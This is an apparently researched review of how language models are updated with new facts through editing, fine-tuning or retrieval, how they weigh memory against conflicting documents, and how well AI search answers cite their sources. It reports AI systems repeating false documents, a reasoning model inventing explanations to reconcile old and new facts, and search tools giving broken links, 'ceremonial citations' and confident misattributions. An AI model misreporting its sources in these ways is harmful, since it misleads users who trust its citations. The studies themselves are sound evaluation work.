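The largest direct comparison of editing with retrieval is WikiBigEdit, which Thede and colleagues built from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 questions in eight batches. They tested five models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. Before any update, the models got about 82% of the questions wrong.

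The editing methods ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE, which stores edits in extra copies of some weights, lasted longer but had lost nearly all its gains within 10,000 updates. Retrieval was nearly three times as accurate as the editing methods on the updated questions, but took up to twice as long per answer.

That lead is overstated because the store held the questions and answers themselves. The system embedded each stored question, so a user who asked in the same words got a perfect match, with the answer attached. Its near-perfect score on those questions shows little more than that a lookup table works. Its scores on other wordings are more informative, and they were still far better than the editors'. It correctly answered 79% of reworded questions and 66% of questions written in the style of a pirate, a detective or some other character. But the system never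 had to find a fact in the middle of a news article, or choose between an old article and a new one.

Retrieval also got worse at older facts as the store grew. Each new batch added entries that resembled the old ones, so the right entry was less likely to be one of the two that the system fetched. The old entries were intact and a better search could have found them, but the user would still have seen a wrong answer.

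For questions that combined two facts, the system found both only 10% of the time, and even the first less than half the time. The wording of the questions is part of the reason. For example, answering "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" requires knowing that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question doesn't contain the word "iPod", so it doesn't resemble the entry for the second fact. A search agent would look for the facts one after the other, but this system made a single search.

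Thede and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, and it beat the specialized editing methods. It worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, but then the model began to forget, until it was no better than before the updates and on some measures worse. They largely prevented this by merging, which meant averaging the newly trained LoRA weights with the earlier ones in a fixed ratio after each batch. With merging, the model learned more slowly at first but kept improving over all eight batches, and its answers to earlier questions sometimes got better as it trained on later ones. Merging also adds no time to each answer. For an operator who can't run a search with every question, it is a stronger alternative to retrieval than ROME is.

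The editing methods in this comparison date from 2022 to 2024. Later methods still work after thousands of edits, so the collapse seen with the earlier ones is weak evidence about the later ones. But few of the later methods have been tested on real updates at this scale.

### A reasoning model, edited or given documents

Ren and colleagues, whose theory of fragile directions tries to explain why edited models collapse, also ran a broad comparison that included AlphaEdit. For retrieval, they used SCR, a lookup method that three of them, He, Song and Sun, had proposed a year earlier. They describe SCR as a simple reference point, not a competitor, but they had a stake in its success.

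The table gives scores for a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion weights after a sequence of edits drawn from the ZsRE questions. The model wrote its answers freely and another model judged their meaning, so teacher forcing didn't inflate the scores.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.36 | 6.47 |
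| ROME | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| GRACE | 38.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.03 | 15.13 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.00 | 35.00 | 8.00 | 7.62 | 24.16 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90.00 | 90.00 | 15.50 | 45.26 | 60.19 |

The locality column evidently shows the percentage of correct answers, not agreement with the original model, because the model with no update scored 15.5% rather than 100%. SCR also scored 15.5%, so it did no harm on this measure. AlphaEdit roughly halved that score.

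SCR was already ahead after a single edit, averaging 56.59 to AlphaEdit's 22.35, so accumulated damage explains only part of its lead. The gap in portability is the most striking, because a model that reads a fact can reason from it as it answers. Still, SCR failed on more than half of the questions about a fact's consequences.

AlphaEdit did better on Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the same size, averaging 35.48. Ren and colleagues read some of the reasoning model's answers and found that an edit could make the model produce the right next word, but the model often returned to the old fact as it reasoned at length. Sometimes it invented an explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one. A user who reads the reasoning to check the answer could become more confident in a mistake.

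Most tests of editing change one fact at a time, but a news event rarely changes only one. If a rival bought Norvale, its owner, chief executive, headquarters and ship names might all change. Ren and colleagues tested methods on such events using ELKEN, a dataset in which each update involves several people, things and attributes. Most editing methods struggled with even one event and almost completely failed after a sequence of them. AlphaEdit also did much worse than it does on single facts, while SCR performed best in nearly every setting. An article about the takeover already describes how the changes are related, whereas an editing method has to break that description into separate prompts and answers.

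Ren and colleagues don't reject editing outright. They say it may still work under carefully limited conditions or with better safeguards against damage.

### Time to update and time to answer

Editing is slower than retrieval when the operator makes an update but faster when someone asks a question. Ren and colleagues found that no method was fast at both. Methods that store updates as text were the quickest to update, followed by those that store embeddings, those that store hidden states, and those that change the weights. An edited model answers as fast as the original, whereas SCR has to search and then read a longer input.

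If an edit takes $E$ seconds and retrieval adds $d$ seconds to each answer, editing saves computing time once users have asked more than roughly $E/d$ questions per updated fact. For example, if an edit takes 10 seconds and a lookup adds half a second, the break-even point is 20 questions per fact. A chatbot that updates 100 facts a month would break even after 2,000 questions, which a popular one would receive within minutes. With 100,000 updates a month, it would need 2 million questions to break even, and the edits would take more than 11 days on one machine.

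Most of those facts are obscure, and users may never ask about them, but editing requires work on each one in advance. Retrieval requires almost no work on a fact until someone asks about it, but a system that searches before every answer delays the ones that didn't need a search.

A live web search usually costs more than a lookup in a local store. In Braintrust's tests, switching GPT-5.6 Terra from its built-in search to another service saved 3.4 seconds and about half a cent per question, or roughly $5,000 a month for a million questions. These savings matter to an operator, but a user is better off waiting a few seconds than getting a wrong name.

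### Where training on facts does better

Two studies from 2026 examined what it takes to train facts into a model's weights one after another. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 4B twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained it on just the bare statement of each fact in two formats, the model answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning all twenty. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46%. The original model reached 91% with the fact in its prompt, although under more lenient marking.

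In a further experiment, training the later facts on varied examples instead of repeated statements raised accuracy on the earlier fact by about 38 points. Changing how the earlier fact itself was trained made no clear difference. An operator therefore can't protect Osei's name by training it more thoroughly if next week's updates rely on repeated statements.

Some trace of the forgotten facts remained in the model. When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept about 69% of the probability it had gained from training. This fits Calderon and Yona's conclusion that recall is the harder problem.

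In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small models on sentences such as "The capital of X is Y", using invented countries. The models could then complete "The capital of X is" but almost never "Capital of X:", and training four times as long didn't help. Models that had earlier been trained on several forms of request, with entirely different facts, answered the second form 97.7% of the time. Earlier training on currencies worked nearly as well as training on capitals. Commercial chatbots are trained on many forms of request, so they probably have less trouble with changes in wording. But the result helps explain why an edit that passes its own test can fail in a slightly different sentence.

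Training did better than retrieval in a medical study. For *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) collected 6,196 findings about cancer treatments, for example that one drug combination is inferior to another for a certain stage of colon cancer. They used twelve methods to give five models 283 findings from 2025 onward, in weekly batches, and asked whether the first treatment in each comparison was superior to, inferior to or no different from the second.

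| Method | Question used for the update | Reworded question | Treatments in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training, average of three methods | +49 points | +36 | +19 |
| MEMOIR, an editor with added memory | +60 | +51 | +14 |
| Retrieval with BM25 | +11 | little change | little change |

AlphaEdit left the models 9 points worse than before on the updated questions, and MEMIT gained 21.

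This looks like the opposite of WikiBigEdit's result, even though Lukas Thede led both studies. Much of the difference probably comes from what the search had to find. WikiBigEdit's store contained the test questions with their answers, while the medical study's evidence came from abstracts of published research, which are long, full of abbreviations and similar to one another. BM25 had the right evidence among its top three results only about 40% of the time. A search agent did no better, though the models had only 4 to 8 billion weights and a stronger model might search better. The test also favoured training in one respect, because the question in the first column is the one used in training.

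When the researchers put the correct evidence in the context themselves, scores rose by 20 to 50 points on every kind of task, including open comparisons and treatment recommendations, on which none of the twelve methods brought a meaningful gain. The models could use a document much of the time when they had one, so the problem was mainly the search. After training on later batches, the trained models lost 20 to 30 points on earlier findings, and their general abilities declined by a few percent. Retrieval caused almost no such losses.

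So training on facts can work better than lookup when the search is poor. Being able to read the retrieved abstract doesn't help a doctor if it is the wrong one. Training may also help when nothing in a request prompts a search. If a user asks for a letter to the head of Norvale without asking who that is, a chatbot that doesn't run a search will address it to Keller. A model trained on varied examples of Osei's appointment might get the name right without searching. The operator could instead run a search on every request, but then all users would have to wait for it, including those whose requests don't need one.

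## What a model does when its memory and a document disagree

Even if the search works and the press release about Daniel Osei reaches the model, the model reads it using weights that favour "Ruth Keller", because years of older articles shaped them. Retrieval doesn't control how much the press release influences the answer. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between a model's memory and a text a knowledge conflict.

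The model can make two opposite errors. It can give an outdated answer from memory, such as "Keller", despite a genuine press release that contradicts it. Or it can accept a false document over a correct memory, for example by repeating a forum post that names the wrong person. A model that followed every document would never make the first error, but it would repeat every falsehood it read. Ignoring all documents would have the opposite effect, so a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

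### How the main error changed

Researchers first worried that a model would stick to its memory and ignore the document. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5, a Google language model, to answer questions from a passage. They then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, for example, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. A model trained on search questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time.

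To compare models, they took the answers that matched either name and calculated the share that came from memory. If $p_o$ is the rate of original answers and $p_s$ the rate of substituted ones, this share is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

On questions from the training set or similar to it, the share of answers drawn from memory rather than the document rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Training with poorly matched passages also made a model rely more on memory, probably because it had learned that passages often lack the answer.

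This experiment scored "Germany" as an error, although it is the true answer. That is reasonable for a study of updates, because a real update also contradicts what the model learned. But a model that answered "Germany" because the passage was absurd got the same score as one that ignored passages altogether.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each paired with a document that held either the true answer or an altered one. When the model's memory was right and the document was false, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The other four models fell between 40% and 63%. When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, the six models kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time.

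By 2024, accepting falsehoods was by far the more common error in this kind of test. These models had some reason to defer to documents, since GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly from memory and 97% with the right article. False documents were far more common in the test than they normally are in a company's document store, so the 61% doesn't predict how often a user would be misled.

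### Rates in newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a simpler test on newer commercial and open models. The test used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, and put a one-sentence false answer before each. In a second version, the model first gave its own answer, and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. A third version, with 100 of the questions, told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

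| Model | False sentence only, famous subject | After its own answer, obscure subject | After its own answer, famous subject | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

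The 98.7% is less alarming than it looks because a bare statement followed by a question resembles a reading exercise, and a user who writes one may well want the answer from the statement. The models also knew only 40% to 62% of the answers beforehand, so on obscure subjects the false sentence often replaced a wrong guess. The result in the fourth column is harder to excuse, because GPT-5.5 had usually just given its own answer about a famous subject and still switched to the false one 71% of the time.

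Telling the first three models to use their own knowledge seems to protect them well. However, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, got a much worse result from GPT-5.2 with a similar instruction. The model scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. Their passages were realistic texts rather than single sentences, which probably made them harder to ignore. GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error. Told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the two agreed.

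*RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested whole collections of faulty documents. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles and had a language model write corrupted versions of each. Five models answered 700 of the questions, using the five articles closest to each one. In the false collection, every article gave a plausible wrong answer. The mixed collection held the correct articles along with twelve corrupted versions of each.

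| Model | No documents | Correct | False | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% |

The five models score almost the same with correct articles, so testing only on correct documents wouldn't show an operator which model to trust with false ones. Knowing more answers didn't protect a model either, since Qwen3-32B knew more than Opus 4.6 but lost 70 points with false articles, while Opus lost 25. That left Opus only four points below its score without any documents, which shows that a model can reject most false documents and still benefit from correct ones. Rejecting false documents may be easier on exam questions than on questions about Norvale, because a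 model can often work out the answer to a science problem but can only recall the name of a chief executive.

The scores for the mixed collection are less encouraging than they look. About 79% of the retrieved text came from corrupted articles, but half of the corrupted versions contained only wrong numbers or irrelevant filler, and these versions seem to have revealed the right answer. Llama scored 42% without documents and about 96% with the lighter kinds of filler, which would be impossible if the filler held no information.

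The models in these tests are a generation or so behind the best ones of late 2026, which may weigh documents better.

### What shifts the balance

Models are less likely to follow a document when they are confident in their own answer. In ClashEval, each 10-point rise in the probability of the model's own answer made it between 1 and 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. Jeripity Venkata's results for famous and obscure subjects show a similar pattern. A model has probably read little about Norvale, so it would usually accept the press release about Osei, but it would accept a hoax about Norvale almost as readily. Models are therefore least likely to reject a bad document on obscure subjects, where users most need retrieval.

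Models are less likely to repeat a document's claim when it is implausible. When a document gave 45 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, GPT-4o repeated it, although the correct figure in the test was 30 mg. When the document gave 300 mg, GPT-4o instead answered 20 mg, its own wrong figure. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when told to use its own knowledge, recovered to 71.8% if the contradicting passage was absurd. One such passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. This offers some protection against nonsense, but not against plausible errors such as a false name for a chief executive.

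Small changes in wording can affect whether a model answers from memory more than anything about the fact does. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Rewording the question, for example by starting it with "Of course, the capital of", changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Larger models relied on memory more, as larger T5 models had in 2021, though the effect varied between model families. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the text more often.

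This sensitivity helps explain why studies disagree about how readily models accept new facts. Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, put invented changes to facts into the prompts of two small models. When the words "Imagine that" introduced the changes, Llama 3.1 8B adopted 61% of them and Qwen2.5 7B adopted 48%. When the prompt also included well-chosen examples of facts that had changed and facts that hadn't, both models adopted 89%. An operator whose chatbot keeps answering "Keller" may be able to fix it by rewriting the prompt.

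The apparent source of a document also matters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting records about an invented person, place or organization, so the models could not answer from memory. Each record was labelled with an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

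Those preferences are sensible, but repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to make models switch to it. If a search returns one announcement about Osei and three copies of an old article about Keller, the model may follow the article, even though the extra copies add no evidence.

An old article can mislead without containing anything false. A 2023 profile of Keller was accurate in 2023, but it doesn't show who runs Norvale now. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of document on six open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. For example, a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 might come with a passage giving the correct wage for 2016. Among questions the models could answer from memory, such a passage led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a false passage about the right date.

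In a separate test, when a passage was accurate but didn't apply, the models recognized this only 62% of the time. Telling the models to use only passages that applied, and otherwise to decline to answer, cut the wrong answers these passages caused from 29% to 15%. But correct answers also fell, from 57% to 7%, because the models declined most of the questions. That may be the right tradeoff for a question about drug doses, but it would make a general chatbot nearly useless whenever the search returned a passage that didn't apply.

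### A thousand edits, and the facts nobody edited

If a model's weights determine how it treats documents, changing the weights might change that treatment, even for facts the edits never mentioned. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing*, tested this by making 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then giving it passages about 174 other facts, none of which shared a subject with an edit. The unedited model had answered questions about all 174 facts confidently and correctly.

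For each fact, Anand compared the model's remembered answer with an alternative and wrote four passages. One agreed with the memory. The other three gave the alternative, presented as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. The measure is the log-odds of the two answers after the model has read passage $c$ with question $q$:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

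The score is zero when the model gives both answers the same probability, positive when the alternative is more likely and negative when the answer from memory is more likely. If the model, after reading a passage, gives "Osei" a probability of 0.8 and "Keller" 0.2, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. A score far from zero means a confident choice.

After editing, the scores for different facts moved closer together. Some scores rose while others fell, so the average is a poor measure of this change. Anand therefore measured the spread of the scores and whether the model's confident choices were still its best ones.

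The second measure uses a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate when the system answers only its most confident question, then its two most confident, and so on. For example, a system might answer four questions and get one wrong. If the wrong answer is its least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, which average about 6%. If the wrong answer is its most confident, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 52%. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but only in the first could the system avoid its error by declining to answer when unsure. The area under the curve is essentially this average, so a larger area is worse.

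Anand compared the edited models with one that had random noise added to its weights, equal in size to the changes from fine-tuning. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam used in earlier tests of edited models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of scores, compared with before | Increase in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.000 | 0 |
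| Matched noise | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.978 | 0.005 |
| Cautious fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.622 | 0.102 |

The fine-tuned model did exactly as well on MMLU as before, yet its area rose about twenty times as much as with matched noise. Among the most confident quarter of its choices, errors rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. An operator who relied on the usual tests would have missed this, because they check what a model answers and not how it chooses between its memory and a document. (AlphaEdit reduced the model to guessing on MMLU, so its result says little about documents in particular.)

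The unchanged MMLU score could easily hide a small loss of ability, since all the scores are multiples of 0.0025, as they would be on a test of 400 questions. Perplexity also nearly tripled. Random noise strong enough to raise perplexity to 25.97 increased the area by 0.088, compared with 0.107 for the fine-tuned model. Anand replies that this noise also cut the MMLU score to 0.3725, while fine-tuning left it unchanged. MEMIT seems to be the stronger evidence, because the area rose nearly as much as it did with fine-tuning, while perplexity rose only slightly and the MMLU score fell by about two points.

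Fine-tuning typically made the model more likely to answer from memory, while MEMIT made it slightly more likely to follow the passage. In the Norvale example, a fine-tuned model might miss Osei's appointment and a MEMIT-edited model might repeat the forum post, even though nobody had edited any facts about the company.

Anand then let the models answer freely with retrieved documents. The store held a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for every question, along with 600 unrelated ones, and the search returned all three competing documents each time. All the models received the same documents, so differences in search can't explain the results. Accuracy fell from 0.592 before editing to 0.454 after MEMIT and 0.471 after fine-tuning. The drop for MEMIT is about 24 fewer correct answers out of 174 questions.

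The result is worrying, but the study has clear limits. It has a single author and tested two models with about 7 billion weights each. The retrieval test put two bad documents beside every good one, so the losses would probably be smaller with an ordinary document store. On Mistral, the second model, the fine-tuned version's area rose by 0.047, 0.090 or 0.149 depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits. All three increases are well above the effect of noise, but they differ so much that the size of the harm is very uncertain. The scores also didn't reliably predict which individual answers would go wrong after MEMIT.

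Two features of the design raise further doubts. The three contradicting passages gave the same alternative answer and differed only in how they presented it, so the model had to use the wording to tell a genuine update from a falsehood. Real documents offer other clues, such as dates and publishers. The edits were also false, taken from CounterFact, and training a model on a thousand falsehoods might affect how it treats evidence in ways that a thousand true updates would not.

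### Using edits and retrieval together

Anand's results suggest that edits can weaken retrieval, which is a problem for an operator who edits in the most urgent facts and relies on retrieval to correct any mistakes in the edits. The risk applies to every question that triggers a search, so a correction that only a few users needed could worsen the answers for ten thousand users asking about unedited facts. An operator with enough memory to run two models could avoid this by sending questions that need a search to an unedited copy.

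There is also evidence that a correct document can repair an error. A simulated search weakened a falsehood that Slocum and colleagues had trained into a model. Wang and colleagues gave unedited models a correct passage alongside the misleading one. Errors from false passages fell from 75.4% to 21.0%, and errors from accurate but inapplicable passages fell to 0.9%.

The false passage misled the models 38.1% of the time when it came first and 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first. Ranking by similarity alone can put the wrong passage first, as with Keller's old profile.

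A more accurate memory can also help a model judge documents. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a study of conflicts across languages, models resisted misleading evidence best when their memory was correct in both languages and worst when it was wrong in both. A successful edit might therefore help a model reject a hoax about the edited fact, even if it harms the model's judgement about other facts.

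Training can directly change how a model weighs evidence, although some methods reduce one error by encouraging the other. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted names to the training set, which cut the share of answers from memory on familiar questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. But the substituted passages were mostly false, so the model learned to follow whatever it read. Schuster and colleagues aimed more narrowly to reduce the effect of repetition, and their fine-tuning cut it by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

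A correction can also work without training. Wu and colleagues had the model answer with and without the document, measured its confidence in each answer relative to its usual confidence in that situation, and kept the answer with the higher relative confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It accepted false documents about a third as often as before, but kept wrong answers from memory four times as often. This method depends on the model being more confident when it is right, an ability that Anand found weaker after editing. An operator who combines edits with retrieval should therefore test the edited model on conflicting documents about both edited and unedited facts.

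## What users can check when an answer comes with sources

Some of a model's answers will be wrong however well it weighs its documents, and Pinter and Elhadad's case for retrieval relies partly on users checking the sources. If a user asks who runs Norvale and the model answers Daniel Osei, checking helps only if the answer links to a real page, the page is trustworthy and supports that name, and the user opens it.

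An answer from edited weights gives the user none of this to check. If the developer published its log of edits, a user could look up Norvale there and find the press release. But the answer wouldn't show that it depended on an edit, and the log wouldn't cover the far more numerous facts the model learned in training.

### Missing and broken links

A chatbot that can search the web doesn't always do so. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a test by Wired after the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Some chatbots got the news badly wrong, and one said the capture hadn't happened.

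Links can also be missing when a search has run. Google's AI Overviews are summaries of web pages, written by its Gemini model and shown above the ordinary search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They received 3,481 overviews, of which 327 had no citations. Citations were missing from 6.4% of overviews for low-risk questions and 17.6% of those for high-risk ones, such as possible emergencies. Many of the questions were longer than a normal search. Among short, single questions, 5.8% of overviews had no citations, and the uncited overviews were less concentrated in the high-risk group.

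The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested whether AI search tools link to the right page. *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports the results from early 2025. The researchers gave eight tools excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to an error page. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times.

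Few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt, so the 60% doesn't estimate how often ordinary answers have bad links. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites, and the researchers ran each query only once. The invented addresses are still a serious fault. Users discover them on clicking, but a link to the wrong article is harder to spot.

### Links that don't support the sentence

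*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) measures citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose an answer about Norvale makes four statements. Two have one supporting link each, the third has an irrelevant link, and the fourth has none. Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 2/3, or 67%. Human judges found a recall of 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI, and an average precision of 74.5% across four search engines. These figures come from early products, so they are mainly a starting point.

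The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study of news answers with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common type, with significant ones in 31% of answers. They included missing links, false attributions and unsupported claims. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described some references as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

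Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%. The questions first asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which may have made Gemini look worse. Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to other outlets or giving no link.

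The broadcasters were judging how AI companies treated their journalism, and they want more control over its use. They didn't rate ordinary search results or human summaries by the same standard. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in the later one. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

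In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked individual claims instead of whole answers. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending searches, mostly about sport and entertainment, and collected 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with every page its overview cited.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
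|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to about 11% of claims. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its cited source, the spacecraft would only loop around it. The true rate may be lower than 11%, because the researchers didn't read the social media posts that some overviews cited. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would be about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the program read them.

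The unsupported claims seem to cluster in certain overviews. If the 11% of claims that were unsupported had been spread randomly across overviews, about 22% of overviews with the average of 13 claims would have had none, but 42% of all overviews had none.

Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for health. Their classifier, HallOumi, found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. It was too strict, so they corrected the figure using 100 statements that people had also judged. People considered 67 of these supported, and HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67. It also accepted 3 of the other 33. If $p$ is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should therefore accept

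$$\tfrac{51}{67}\,p + \tfrac{3}{33}\,(1-p)$$

Setting this equal to 0.471 gives $p$ = 56.7%. The plausible range is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction depends on only 100 statements. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If we count those as unsupported and leave out statements whose cited pages the researchers couldn't read, only about 40% of factual statements were supported by a cited page.

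Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in their 74 health overviews, so the subject of health doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. Agnoli and colleagues asked longer and harder questions. They also checked each statement against the pages attached to it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview. The units differ too, because one of Agnoli's statements may contain several claims, and a single unsupported detail could make the whole statement count as unsupported. A user who clicks the link beside a sentence is making roughly the same check as Agnoli and colleagues.

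### Whether the source is any good

A sentence can match its source and still be wrong or misleading. In the EBU study, Czech Radio found that ChatGPT and Copilot cited a site that Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Perplexity used a satirical column about Tesla drivers as if it were a news report. It also told Georgia's public broadcaster that Elon Musk had not given a Nazi salute, according to the broadcaster, because the broadcaster's site had no information about it.

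Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews choose worse sources than ordinary search does. Xu and colleagues scored websites' credibility from 0 to 1 using expert and crowd ratings. Overview sources averaged 0.732 and first-page results 0.611. But many people look only at the top few results, and the first three scored slightly higher than the overview sources for the same searches (0.753 against 0.736). In the health study, overviews cited more commercial publishers such as WebMD, while ordinary results included more government and academic sites. The overview sources scored slightly lower on four of six quality criteria.

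Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete, and those without citations scored about the same as the rest (40.4% and 39.2%). This suggests that a citation is a poor sign that medical advice is right, but it doesn't show that checking sources is useless. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and users can't find an omission by following a link unless they read beyond the cited sentence. Errors in the automatic grading would also hide a weak relationship between how well statements are supported and how accurate or complete an overview is.

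Some omissions and errors could do harm. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named specific inaccurate or dangerous claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained at least one of these claims.

### What users do with links

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations earned no more trust than one. They recruited 303 people online and let each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

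ChatGPT wrote every answer before the program searched Google for related pages and attached links to them. So even the relevant links weren't the source of the answer, yet they increased trust in it.

Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, which suggests that some noticed the difference. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but when participants had checked a random link, their average rating was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no links. The main comparison also seems to treat every rating as independent, although each person gave ten, so it probably overstates how certain the effect is.

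Participants checked the links on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Hovering the mouse over a link to see its address counted as checking, so they may have read the linked pages even less often. Those who checked gave lower ratings, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it.

Surveys and click data from outside the laboratory show the same pattern. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without increasing users' satisfaction. Before such summaries, users usually had to open a page to get an answer, and so saw who had published it, but now opening the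 page is an extra step.

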